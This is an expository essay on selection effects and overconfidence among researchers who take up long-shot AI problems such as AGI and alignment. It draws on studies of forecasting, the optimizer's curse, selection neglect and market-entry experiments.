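# Selection Effects in Who Works on Long-Shot AI Problems

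## What counts as a long shot, and three kinds of overconfidence

A selection effect is a difference between a group and everyone else that comes from who joins the group, stays in it or gets heard, and not from anything its members learn there. Some problems in artificial intelligence (AI) research, such as building a machine with the full range of human abilities or making very capable systems safe, have long looked unlikely to be solved by any one researcher or group. The people who choose to work on them anyway may be those who rate the odds of success highest. Much of the evidence comes from economists and psychologists who have looked for the same pattern in gamblers, entrepreneurs, inventors and doctoral students.

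Even if the people who enter such fields are more optimistic than those who stay out, they are not necessarily more mistaken. A group can be optimistic because it is well informed, in which case the outsiders are wrong.

### The arithmetic of a long shot

A long shot is a project with a low chance of success and a very large payoff if it succeeds. Whether it is worth attempting depends on its expected value, the chance of success multiplied by the payoff, set against the cost. Take a project that costs one year of work, has a 2% chance of success, and would be worth 100 years of work if it succeeded:

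0.02 × 100 = 2

The expected return is twice what the researcher puts in, and the project stays worthwhile until the chance of success drops below 1%. A researcher who knows the 2% figure exactly, and can bear the likely loss, has good reason to go ahead but still has a 49 in 50 chance of failing. Fifty such researchers on independent projects can expect one success on average, and there is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that all of them fail. If they all did, an outsider would see fifty wasted years and suspect delusion, although nobody had misjudged anything.

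Choosing a long shot is not evidence of overconfidence, because a person who believes in a 2% chance makes the same choice as one who believes in 20%, or one who simply enjoys a gamble. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) faced the same difficulty with racetrack betting in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, which used data on 6.4 million horse starts in the United States. Bets on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while always backing the favourite lost 5.5%. Bettors who like risk would produce that pattern, and so would bettors who overestimate small chances. Simple bets on the winner fit both explanations equally well, so Snowberg and Wolfers also examined compound bets, such as naming the first and second horse in order. Misjudged probabilities explained the prices of those bets better than a taste for risk did.

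Research careers have no such second market. They do offer fame, and Snowberg and Wolfers point out that "bragging rights" from a long-odds win would look just like a taste for risk in the betting data. Finding out what researchers believe about the odds therefore requires asking them.

### Three AI problems and their changing odds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, was a marginal research aim in the 2000s. The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, according to TIME. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2002 and popularised it with Ben Goertzel, a former boss. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), a hostile account, describes how AGI went from a fringe concept to a central narrative of the technology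 industry. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to an extract in Machine Learning Times.

AI companies now also work on alignment, the problem of making very capable AI systems behave as their makers intend. Legg has led a DeepMind team that works on it, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found a company, Safe Superintelligence, devoted to it. The problem is still open, but in 2023 Legg told TIME that there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved it by 2028. By that estimate, alignment is not a long shot. Nobody knows the true chance, so calling a problem a long shot means that most informed people at the time thought success was unlikely.

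Famous open problems in mathematics are the third case, and some of these long shots have succeeded. People had tried and failed for generations to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, observed that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found working with the company's model, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. In July Alpöge had used another version of Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra, as Smithsonian magazine's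 *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

No claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been accepted so far. A poor record like this is good evidence about the typical attempt but weaker evidence about the next one, especially when the tools have changed.

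### Three beliefs behind one decision

A researcher who takes up a long shot in the hope of personally solving it is relying on three separate beliefs: that the problem can be solved soon, that this approach will solve it, and that he or she will be the one to do it. The chances multiply. Suppose someone puts 40% on a solution within ten years, 25% on the chosen approach being the one that works if there is a solution, and 20% on getting there first if the approach works:

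0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.02

Suppose the same person overestimates each figure by half, at 60%, 37.5% and 30%. The product rises to 6.75%, more than three times the correct answer, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

An example from mathematics in 2026 shows how these beliefs can differ. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a related result. The mathematician James Maynard, quoted in Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, saw no pathway to the hypothesis from any of the approaches used. The hypothesis was proved three months later. Maynard's remark was about the approaches, so a proof by other means would not contradict it, but anyone who had read it as a forecast about the problem would have been badly wrong.

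In the Navier–Stokes case, the approach was right, but the people who developed it weren't the ones who solved the problem. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method, called forcing, that OpenAI's system used. "We're a little bit in shock," Córdoba told Scientific American.

Surveys that ask when AGI will arrive measure only the first belief. A researcher who expects AGI soon may still think their own chance of building it is negligible, and one who expects it late may have great faith in a method of their own.

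### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

"Overconfidence", like "optimism", is one word for several errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence in the psychological literature.

**Overestimation** is rating one's own performance or chance of success higher than it is, such as believing you got five quiz questions right when you got three. For *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers* (2020), Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj surveyed 1,330 chemistry doctoral students at leading American departments, about 15% of those invited. According to a summary by UMass Amherst, the students put their chance of a tenure-track post at a research-intensive university at 24% on average, when the historical figure was about 5%. Most also expected too much of their publications. Among those who gave themselves at least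 an even chance of a lead-author paper in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*, 4.6% had one four years later, compared with under 1% of all respondents. The most optimistic students therefore had better prospects than their classmates but overestimated them by much more. The survey covered only enrolled students, so it cannot show whether they were more optimistic, or more wrong, than people who never started a doctorate.

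**Overplacement** is overrating oneself relative to others. The chemistry students showed none on average, since they gave their peers a 24.5% chance of getting the same posts. But when Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, asked 11,050 researchers in Sweden how well they followed good research practice compared with others in their field, about 44% rated themselves better and fewer than 1% rated themselves worse. The study did not measure actual conduct, so it could not identify which respondents were mistaken. A few very bad actors could in principle leave many people truly above the average, but it is hard to believe that almost nobody falls below it.

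**Overprecision** is being too sure that one's estimate is right, which shows up as ranges that are too narrow. It is easy to check for in physics because physicists publish a margin of uncertainty with each measurement. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. If the margins were right and errors followed the usual bell curve, the result would exceed 2 in 4.6% of pairs. In particle physics, it exceeded 2 in 16% of pairs. Bailey attributes the excess largely to mistakes and unknown sources of error, so this is overprecision in the published figures, not necessarily in what the physicists privately believed.

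The distinctions matter because the three errors don't go together. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants a series of ten-question quizzes. On the hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 on average and thought they had scored 1.50, yet they placed themselves too low against a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores and placed themselves too high.

The explanation Moore and Healy offer does not require vanity. After a quiz, a person's estimate of his or her own score is a weighted average,

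estimate = α × m + (1 − α) × y

where m is the score the person expected beforehand, y is the impression gained from taking the quiz, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when the impression is less reliable. Someone who expected 5 and scored 1 might guess 2. Information about other people is worse still, so the guess about them stays closer to 5, say at 3. The result is a person who overestimates and feels below average. Overprecision fell outside this explanation and turned up at every level of difficulty: ranges that should have held the true score about 90% of the time held it 73% of the time.

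On that account, people assigned to a very hard AI problem should overestimate their chances and underrate themselves relative to colleagues. But most researchers working on AGI chose to do so. Cain, Moore and Haran (2013) argue in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* that people enter contests where they rank themselves highly against others, sometimes correctly, even when the task is hard. Evidence for one kind of overconfidence is thus poor evidence for another. Collins notes in *Overconfidence* that drivers' belief that they are better than average does not show that overconfidence led anyone into a disastrous merger. Similarly, someone who predicts AGI too early is wrong about the world but may not have an inflated view of themselves.

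### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In the UMass Amherst summary, close to half of the chemistry students gave themselves a 100% chance of publishing in one of eleven respected chemistry journals, but about 45% of those students did.

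The Brier score turns a set of forecasts into one number. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average the squares. Lower is better. For fifty long shots of which one succeeds:

Forecaster who gives each project 2%: (0.98² + 49 × 0.02²) ÷ 50 = 0.0196

Forecaster who gives each project 20%: (0.80² + 49 × 0.20²) ÷ 50 = 0.0520

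The enthusiast scores much worse. But a forecaster who calls every project impossible scores 0.0200, almost the same as the one who had the odds exactly right, even though anyone following that forecast would have attempted none of fifty projects that were each worth twice their cost. When successes are rare, the Brier score penalizes enthusiasm much more than flat denial.

A single career also provides little evidence of whether someone judged their odds well. A project with a 2% chance of success fails 98% of the time, and one with a 20% chance fails 80% of the time, so one failure barely distinguishes the two. Any test of calibration on long shots has to pool many people or many forecasts.

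### Where selection can act, and what else could explain optimism

Selection can act at four points. First, people who think a problem is tractable are more likely to take it up, and because everyone's estimate contains some error, those who do will tend to include people who overestimated its tractability. Second, people who lose faith may leave. Third, grants and investment may go to those who promise most. Fourth, the people who make their views public may be more optimistic than the rest. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, noted that people who volunteer public predictions about human-level AI give earlier dates than people whom surveyors approach more or less at random.

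None of these filters has to favour optimists. Ganguli and colleagues found that students further along in their doctorates were less likely to be overoptimistic about academic jobs, which could mean that students learn or that the most hopeful drop out. They also told a random subset of students how few graduates had become faculty. A year later, those students had lowered their estimates of their own chances, but the researchers detected no effect on their later career choices. Something other than a mistaken view of the odds seems to have kept people going, at least those already well into their training.

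Besides selection, there are two other possible explanations for insiders' greater optimism. One is that insiders know more, because they see the evidence first and everyone else catches up later. The other is that the job changes what people believe. Working on a project for years with like-minded colleagues may raise anyone's opinion of its prospects, and Grace mentions that people tend to underestimate how long their own plans will take.

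Grace set these accounts side by side to explain why AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did, and thought it hard to imagine that selection at entry played no part, even if everyone was reasonable and equally well informed. Outsiders should defer to the insiders' forecasts if expertise explains the gap, but discount them if the cause is selection or wishful planning. Grace tried to tell the accounts apart by the shape of the predictions, but concluded that they all fitted about equally well. Better evidence would come from checking whether the optimism was there before people joined, as selection at entry implies, or grew afterwards, as an effect of the job implies, and whether the insiders' forecasts turn out better, as expertise implies.

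No single kind of study provides all of that. Theorists can work out when filtering would produce optimism among reasonable people, but not how large the effect is in any actual field. Laboratory experimenters can measure skill exactly and vary who enters, but the stakes are far lower than those of a career. Field data on entrepreneurs and inventors cover real stakes and real failures, but often don't include what people believed when they started. Surveys of AI researchers can show who is more optimistic, but finding out who is more wrong requires dated forecasts and known outcomes. For AGI and alignment, many of those outcomes are still to come.

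## Theory: why people who choose a project overrate it

People can overrate the projects they choose even if none of them is vain or careless with evidence. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, derived this by assuming that people start with different beliefs about what will work and that each person chooses the action they think most likely to succeed.

### Choosing the approach one believes in most

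Suppose two research approaches, A and B, each have a 30% chance of solving a problem. Half the researchers in the field put A at 40% and B at 20%, and the other half think the reverse. The average estimate for each approach is 30%, which is correct. But researchers work on the approach they rate higher, so everyone in the field thinks their own approach has a 40% chance of success when the true chance is 30%.

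People are more likely to choose an approach if they overestimate its promise than if they underestimate it. Those who work on it therefore tend to be too optimistic about it, even though people's estimates in general aren't biased either way.

A prior is what a person believes before seeing the evidence. In many economic models, everyone has the same prior, so people disagree only because they have seen different evidence. In Van den Steen's model, people have different priors, so someone who backs A can know that half the field prefers B and simply think that half is wrong. "Rational" here means that people update their beliefs correctly and act on them, but they need not be right on average about what they have chosen.

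The same mechanism makes people expect to beat their rivals. For example, a researcher working on approach A might give it a 40% chance of success and a rival's approach B 20%, while the rival gives the reverse estimates and the two approaches are actually equally likely to succeed. Unlike Moore and Healy's quiz-takers, people who choose their own approach therefore have a reason to rank themselves too high against others even when the problem is hard.

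Van den Steen also showed that such people will blame failure on outside causes and credit success to their own choice. Suppose a project succeeds only if the approach is sound and nothing outside it goes wrong, and outside trouble strikes half the time. The researcher is 80% sure the approach is sound, and a sceptical colleague is 40% sure. If the project fails, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, leaves the researcher 67% sure that the approach was sound and outside trouble was to blame, and the colleague 25% sure. The researcher's confidence falls below the colleague's original 40% only after three failures in a row, when it reaches 33%.

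Researchers learn even less from failure on a long shot. If outside trouble occurs 95% of the time, one failure lowers the researcher's confidence only from 80% to 79%. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), which presents an earlier version of the theory, noted that these biases hinder learning and that two people's estimates of their own contributions to a joint result will often add up to more than 100%.

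Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, extended the argument to overprecision. For example, a forecaster might have two equally reliable sources, each with an error variance of 1 and so a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1. The forecaster believes that one has a precision of 1.5 and the other 0.5, which is right on average. The forecaster therefore weights them 75% to 25% and expects the combined estimate to have an error variance of 0.5. The actual variance is 0.625, because the forecaster gave more weight to the source they trusted too much. According to Van den Steen, overprecision grows as people get more data, so being well informed does not protect an insider from it.

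### How large the effect can be

A simple model with bell-curve errors gives a sense of the size. Each person has a project in mind, and the true merit of these projects follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Nobody sees the true merit. Each person makes an estimate,

estimate = true merit + error

where the error is independent of the merit and also has mean 0 and variance 1. People take up their project if the estimate exceeds 2.

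The estimates have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41 and about 7.9% of people have an estimate above the bar. The mean estimate among these entrants is about 2.64, but the mean true merit of their projects is about 1.32. Merit and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of a high estimate. About 18% of the entrants have a project whose true merit exceeds 2.

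The entrants' projects are still much better than average. The people who stayed out have projects with a mean merit of about −0.11, which they underrate slightly. Outsiders are therefore right that the entrants are too optimistic, even though the entrants are also right that their projects are better than everyone else's.

It may seem odd that unbiased estimates can mislead in this way. The estimates are unbiased in the sense that if we gather everyone whose true merit is 1, their estimates average 1. But if we gather everyone whose estimate is 2, their true merits also average 1. A person making a decision knows the estimate and not the merit, so only the second average is any use. Bayes' rule supplies it:

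expected merit = estimate × 1 ÷ (1 + error variance ÷ merit variance)

With both variances equal to 1, this means cutting every estimate in half. The entrants' mean estimate of 2.64 becomes 1.32, which is correct.

People who make this correction and require an expected merit above 2 need a raw estimate above 4. About 0.23% of people enter, and their mean corrected estimate and mean true merit are both 2.21. The entrants' estimates are therefore unbiased, even though the filter is much harsher than before. Selection misleads only people who fail to correct for it or who start from the wrong prior. Someone who believes that projects in this field have an average merit of 2, when the true average is 0, will overrate every project by 1 even after applying Bayes' rule correctly.

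For entrants who make no correction, the error depends on how noisy the estimates are and how high the bar is:

| Error variance | Bar | Share who enter | Mean estimate | Mean true merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.7% | 2.45 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 24.0% | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.9% | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.7% | 3.51 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 18.6% | 3.22 | 0.64 |

When estimates of a project's value are noisier, more people take on worse projects with higher expectations. Requiring a higher estimate before starting improves the projects people choose but widens the gap between estimated and actual value. Estimates for long shots tend to be noisy because there are few comparable attempts to learn from, and the required estimate tends to be very high because nothing lower would justify the risk.

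All this assumes that people's errors are independent, but researchers in one field read the same papers and may share a mistake. Suppose everyone makes the same error of +1. About 16% of people enter, and everyone, including those who stay out, overrates their project by 1. If the shared error is −1, about 0.1% enter, and they underrate their projects. Across many such fields, entrants still overrate their projects by 1.32 on average, because the overrated fields attract most of the people. Within any one field, though, entrants and those who stay out are equally wrong, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

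In a different case, many people judge the same problem and make separate errors, as when AI researchers ask whether alignment is tractable. If the problem's true merit is 0, then 2.3% of them will estimate it above 2, and their mean estimate will be 2.37, all of it error. These people could find out that something was wrong by asking why nearly 98% of their colleagues had stayed away. The unilateralist's curse, in which a group acts as soon as its most optimistic member does, is closely related.

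### The optimizer's curse

The same problem arises when one person compares several options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses it for business decisions. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each gets an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. With thirty options the disappointment rises to about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post by lukeprog on the online forum LessWrong.

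The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. But it weakens less than the original article claimed. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original simulation. In the corrected results, a person usually picks the best option but still expects too much of the choice. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the person picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. At two standard deviations apart, the person picks the best one 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.21.

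The remedy is again to shrink each estimate by Bayes' rule before comparing them. If the estimates are equally noisy, this lowers expectations but usually doesn't change the ranking. If some are noisier than others, it can change the decision. A commenter on lukeprog's post illustrated this with ten boxes of coins. One is reliably labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels may be off by up to about twenty, and the highest is 60. Someone who trusts the labels would choose the box marked 60 and get only 45 coins. Similarly, when someone compares a well-understood research problem with a set of speculative ones, the highest estimate is likely to be for a speculative one.

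Another commenter objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. This is a serious difficulty for long shots. To shrink an estimate by the right amount, you have to know how much the merit of such projects varies and how large the errors usually are. An investor who has backed hundreds of start-ups can work that out from the records. There are no records of hundreds of past attempts at building AGI, so two sensible people may disagree about whether to halve an enthusiastic estimate or divide it by ten. Van den Steen's result then applies to them because their priors differ, even though both know about the curse.

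Ordinary decision-makers don't seem to correct much anyway. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, 2018) reports four studies in which students and managers were overoptimistic about the options they chose. In one experiment, described in Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, people looked at the listing sheets of recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They overestimated the price of the house they picked, compared with their estimates for single houses the researchers assigned at random. In a follow-up, people overestimated the price of the house they would go on to choose even before choosing it, so they weren't just justifying a decision they had already made. The bias grew with the uncertainty and the number of options, as the theory predicts, and was also larger when the true values were close together.

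### Learning from projects that went ahead

A person with no prior might look at how earlier projects turned out, but the records cover only projects that somebody thought worth doing. Selection neglect is the failure to allow for this filtering. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) analyzes what happens when everyone in a market is prone to it.

Jehiel's example has equal numbers of lucrative and poor businesses. Investors form an impression of a business before deciding whether to open it. A lucrative business is equally likely to look Good or Medium, and a poor one is equally likely to look Bad or Medium. Investors notice different things, so a business that looks Good to one may look Medium to another. A business that looks Medium has a 50% chance of being lucrative, and Jehiel sets the cost high enough that opening it is not worth the money. Investors who know all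 this open a business only when it looks Good.

A newcomer who doesn't know the odds has a business that looks Medium. The newcomer studies the businesses that the experienced investors opened, and about half look Medium to the newcomer. All of them made money, because the experienced investors had seen something Good in each. The newcomer concludes that Medium businesses always succeed and goes ahead.

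As more newcomers do this, failures begin to enter the records. If everybody opens businesses that look Good or Medium, all the lucrative ones open and so do half of the poor ones. Among the opened businesses that look Medium to a given observer, two-thirds are lucrative. The records are now more accurate but still overstate the true figure of 50%. Jehiel concludes that skilled investors make unskilled ones more overoptimistic, because the better the earlier choices were, the more their results mislead someone who cannot see the reasons for them.

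The bias vanishes if everyone forms the same impression of a given project. In that case, any past project that looks Medium to the newcomer also looked Medium to its founder, so the founder's results are a fair guide. Selection neglect should therefore bias people's judgments most where they judge projects by different features, as they tend to in young or complicated fields.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested these predictions on 192 people in a Berlin laboratory. A project consisted of three rolls of a ten-sided die and succeeded if they added up to at least 22. In the later, high-stakes rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so it was worth investing only if the chance of success exceeded 29.4%. Each participant saw one of the three dice. If it showed s, the chance of success was

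(s² − s) ÷ 200

which comes to 28% for an 8 and 36% for a 9. A risk-neutral participant who did the sums would therefore invest only on a 9 or a 10, which is 20% of the time. The experimenters explained the rules in full and let nobody start before answering seven control questions correctly.

Participants worked in groups of three for 20 rounds. In the main version of the experiment, they saw how the projects the other two had invested in turned out, sorted by the die they themselves could see. When a participant sees a 6, the true chance of success is 15%. But if the others invest only when their own die shows 6 or more, then 30% of the recorded projects with a 6 will have succeeded, just enough to make investing look worthwhile. A participant who took the records at face value would invest on anything from 6 up, or half the time.

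In three other versions, the experimenters changed only the records. In one, participants saw all projects, including those that nobody had invested in. In another, they all saw the same die. In the third, a computer replaced one member of each group, and it could see all three dice and backed only winners. The last column gives the share of die values on which people chose to invest in the final five rounds.

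| What the records showed | Correct rate | Rate if taken at face value | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Chosen projects, same die seen by all | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| Chosen projects, different dice | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| Chosen projects, different dice, one perfect investor | 20% | 58% | 42% |

The order matches the prediction of Jehiel's theory. The 8-point rise from the first version to the third is clear evidence of selection neglect, even though people had been told everything they needed to avoid it, but it is far short of the 30 points that complete neglect would produce. In a further version without the explanation of the rules, people invested even more. People also invested too often when the records were complete, so only about half of the excess investment in the main version comes from selection. Barron and colleagues suggest that some participants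 like investing for its own sake, since fewer than 15% showed a taste for risk in a separate task.

To separate beliefs from such tastes, Barron and colleagues ran a second experiment online. They compared each person's investments with their choices between lotteries with known odds. Some lotteries had the odds a perfect reasoner would infer from the investment task, and others had the odds someone would infer by trusting the records. An overwhelming majority of participants behaved as if they trusted the records at least in part, though less so when the selection process was simpler.

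People in these experiments overrated their projects, but none overrated their own ability. This is overestimation without overplacement, and it differs from reference group neglect, in which people forget that their rivals also chose to compete because they believe they are good.

Learning from filtered records can also make people too pessimistic. *Naive Calibration*, by Antler and Bachi, models a decision-maker who notices that past estimates were too high on average and subtracts the average error from new ones. In the normal model above, entrants fall short of their estimates by 1.32. If everyone subtracts 1.32, only people with raw estimates above 3.32 enter, and they fall short by about 1.90. People then subtract 1.90, which raises the bar again. The bar settles at a raw estimate of about 4.4, above the correct bar of 4, and fewer than half as many people enter as should. Researchers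 in a field embarrassed by its early promises could overreact in this way.

### When rational entrants look overconfident

Some optimism that looks like bias to an outsider may be accurate. Suppose 20% of ventures of some kind succeed, a success earns 3 and a failure loses 1. The expected return is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so a founder who knows only these figures should not enter. But suppose each founder can first run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the venture is good or bad. About 32% of founders get a favourable result, and half of those will succeed. Their expected return is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so they enter. Their forecasts are calibrated, but a researcher who compared their 50% forecasts with the 20% success rate would call them badly overconfident.

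Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, argue that much of the evidence for overconfident entrepreneurs has this flaw, because the studies do not record what founders knew. They add that overconfidence in one's own forecasts need not encourage entry, since a person who trusts a discouraging forecast too much will stay out. Even if overconfident people are more likely to enter, most entrants may not be overconfident. For example, if 10% of people are overconfident, and 30% of them enter compared with 10% of everyone else, a quarter of entrants are overconfident.

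*The impact of learning and overconfidence on entrepreneurial entry and exit* (Chen, Croson and colleagues, 2019) presents a computer model in which entrepreneurs learn about their prospects before and after they enter a market. Even fully rational simulated entrepreneurs could look overconfident to outsiders and seem to take too long to quit. Those who had paid more to enter also persisted longer, which an observer might mistake for the sunk cost fallacy. This is probably because only very encouraging evidence justifies a high entry cost, and it takes a lot of bad news to outweigh such evidence. The same reasoning would apply to a researcher who gave up a secure career for a long shot and is still working on it ten years later.

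Chen and colleagues then added biases to the entrepreneurs in their model. The entrepreneurs whose biases would hurt them most after entry were the most likely to enter. Different confidence biases also tended to occur together among entrants, simply because of what entry required, and the mix changed as some entrepreneurs left. A survey of a field's veterans could therefore misrepresent the people who first joined it.

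Lemoine (2025) shows that even people who learn rationally about their ability from the results of their efforts can overestimate or underestimate it on average.

### Telling a biased entrant from an unbiased one

Entrants who correct their estimates and entrants who don't both choose long shots, usually fail, and are more hopeful than the people who stayed out. Telling them apart requires data on what they expected at the start and how their projects turned out, for everyone who entered, including those who dropped out. In the normal model, entrants who correct their estimates get what they expect on average, and a project they rate one point higher is one point better. For entrants who don't correct, it is only half a point better. Expectations should be compared with the entrants' own results, because comparing them with the success rate of all possible projects would make well-informed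 people look foolish.

A gap between hopes and results would not show what caused it. The house-price experiment suggests narrowing down the cause by assigning some people to projects at random. People who merely neglect selection will judge an assigned project fairly and overrate one they chose, whereas people who are optimistic about everything will overrate both. Telling entrants about the filter should also help. Someone who had overlooked it ought to lower their estimate, but someone with a differing prior already knows that others disagree and has no reason to change theirs. Ganguli and colleagues' chemistry students did lower their estimates after seeing placement figures, which suggests that at least part of their optimism came from missing information.

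Shared errors are the hardest to detect. Start-ups succeed and fail separately, so the results of a few hundred are a fair test of their founders' judgement. But if a thousand researchers all expect AGI by the same year for the same reasons, they will be right or wrong together, so their forecasts provide little more than one test of their judgement.

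## Laboratory experiments on who enters a contest

Economists and psychologists have used laboratory games to test whether people who overrate themselves are more likely to enter a contest.

### The market entry game

The best-known of these experiments, *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999), tested whether people enter contests more readily when success depends on their own skill. In each of eight sessions, players decided simultaneously, without talking, whether to enter a market. Before each round, the experimenters announced whether the market had 2, 4, 6 or 8 places. Players who stayed out kept a $10 stake. Entrants who ranked high enough to get a place shared $50, with the top rank getting the most, and the other entrants lost $10 each.

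If there are at least as many entrants as places, their combined profit is

50 − 10 × (entrants − places)

so five surplus entrants wipe it out.

Ranks were random in half of the 24 rounds. In the other half, they depended on puzzles or a trivia quiz about sports and current events, which players took after making all their entry decisions. Players knew how many people had entered each round but didn't learn their own ranks until the end. The same people played both kinds of round for the same prizes, so a general taste for risk can't explain a difference between the two kinds of round.

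Entrants made a combined profit of $16.87 per round on average when ranks were random, and lost $1.56 when ranks depended on skill. The difference corresponds to nearly two more entrants per round when ranks depended on skill. Players who cared only about average earnings, and knew nothing about their ranks, would keep entering until combined profits were close to zero. By that standard, people entered too rarely when ranks were random and about as often as they should have when ranks depended on skill.

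The serious losses came in sessions where volunteers knew before signing up that their earnings would depend on sports and current-events trivia. Together, these volunteers lost $13.13 per round when ranks depended on skill but made $13.96 when ranks were random. Camerer and Lovallo attributed this to reference group neglect, meaning that the volunteers came because they thought they were good at trivia but forgot that everyone else in the room had come for the same reason.

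For example, someone might know more about sports than 80% of students. If only the better-informed half of students volunteer, that person beats 60% of the volunteers. If only the top quarter volunteer, that person beats 20% of them. A volunteer who expects to beat 80% has judged their own knowledge correctly but misjudged the competition. A doctoral student who was the best mathematician at their university could make the same mistake when choosing a famous problem that also attracts the best mathematicians from other universities.

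Players might instead have entered because they expected few others to. To check, Camerer and Lovallo paid them for correct forecasts of the number of entrants. A forecast of ten entrants for four places implies a combined loss of $10, or $1 per entrant, so a player who makes that forecast and still enters must expect to do better than the average entrant. According to Cain and colleagues, players in the experiment did expect to make money while other entrants lost it.

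*The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry* (Gutierrez, Åstebro and Obloj, 2020) found that people like betting on their own skill when they don't know the exact odds, however confident they are. According to Bocconi University, this preference accounted for 36% of the difference in entry between skill-based and chance-based markets in the experiment. Some of what looked like overconfidence in earlier experiments may therefore have been this preference.

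### Replications with men and women

Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the game with both sexes in every session. In New Zealand, they followed the original design closely with 59 men and 59 women. In the Czech Republic, with 56 men and 56 women, they replaced the quiz with an addition task that men and women did about equally well on. The table shows combined profits per round. The Czech figures are in crowns divided by ten, because the prizes there were numerically ten times as large.

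| Recruits and ranking | Original | New Zealand | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruits, random rank | 19.79 | 25.21 | 26.04 |
| Ordinary recruits, skill rank | 10.83 | 23.75 | 21.04 |
| Knew skill would matter, random rank | 13.96 | 33.33 | 21.04 |
| Knew skill would matter, skill rank | −13.13 | 28.54 | 20.42 |

Profits were still lower when ranks depended on skill, but the gap amounted to only about 0.3 extra entrants per round, compared with 1.8 in the original. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Danková and Servátka reported a partial replication in the 2018 version of their paper, which covered one experiment. After adding the Czech experiment, they wrote that they could not replicate the main finding.

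Self-selection did not increase entry either. In New Zealand, women who knew beforehand that trivia would matter entered 27% of the time, compared with 43% for other women. For men, the figures were 48% and 45%, a difference too small to be reliable. The women had good reason to hold back, since they scored lower on the quiz than the men in the same sessions. In the Czech experiment, where the task favored neither sex, advance notice had no clear effect on entry by men or women.

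Including women doesn't fully explain the failure to replicate, because the men in New Zealand didn't respond significantly more than the women to skill-based ranking. Danková and Servátka point to other differences, including the country, the two decades between the studies, and possibly how they recruited people. Their volunteers scored no better than ordinary recruits in either country, so there was no stronger competition to neglect. Camerer and Lovallo did not report their players' scores, so their volunteers may have been better than other people or may only have thought they were.

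Each of the three experiments had only eight groups, and players in a group react to one another, so none is strong evidence on its own. Reference group neglect is a plausible mistake, but these results don't show that it is general.

### Easy contests and hard ones

Later experiments varied the difficulty of the task, which matters more for long shots. In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied company founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but hadn't, and participants in an entry game. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to competitors. According to Collins's summary, too many people entered the game when the industry looked easy and too few when it looked hard. In *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, Moore and Cain (2007) also found crowding into easy contests, which persisted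 through 12 rounds of full feedback.

This fits Moore and Healy's quiz results, since people who rank themselves too low on hard tasks have less reason to enter hard contests.

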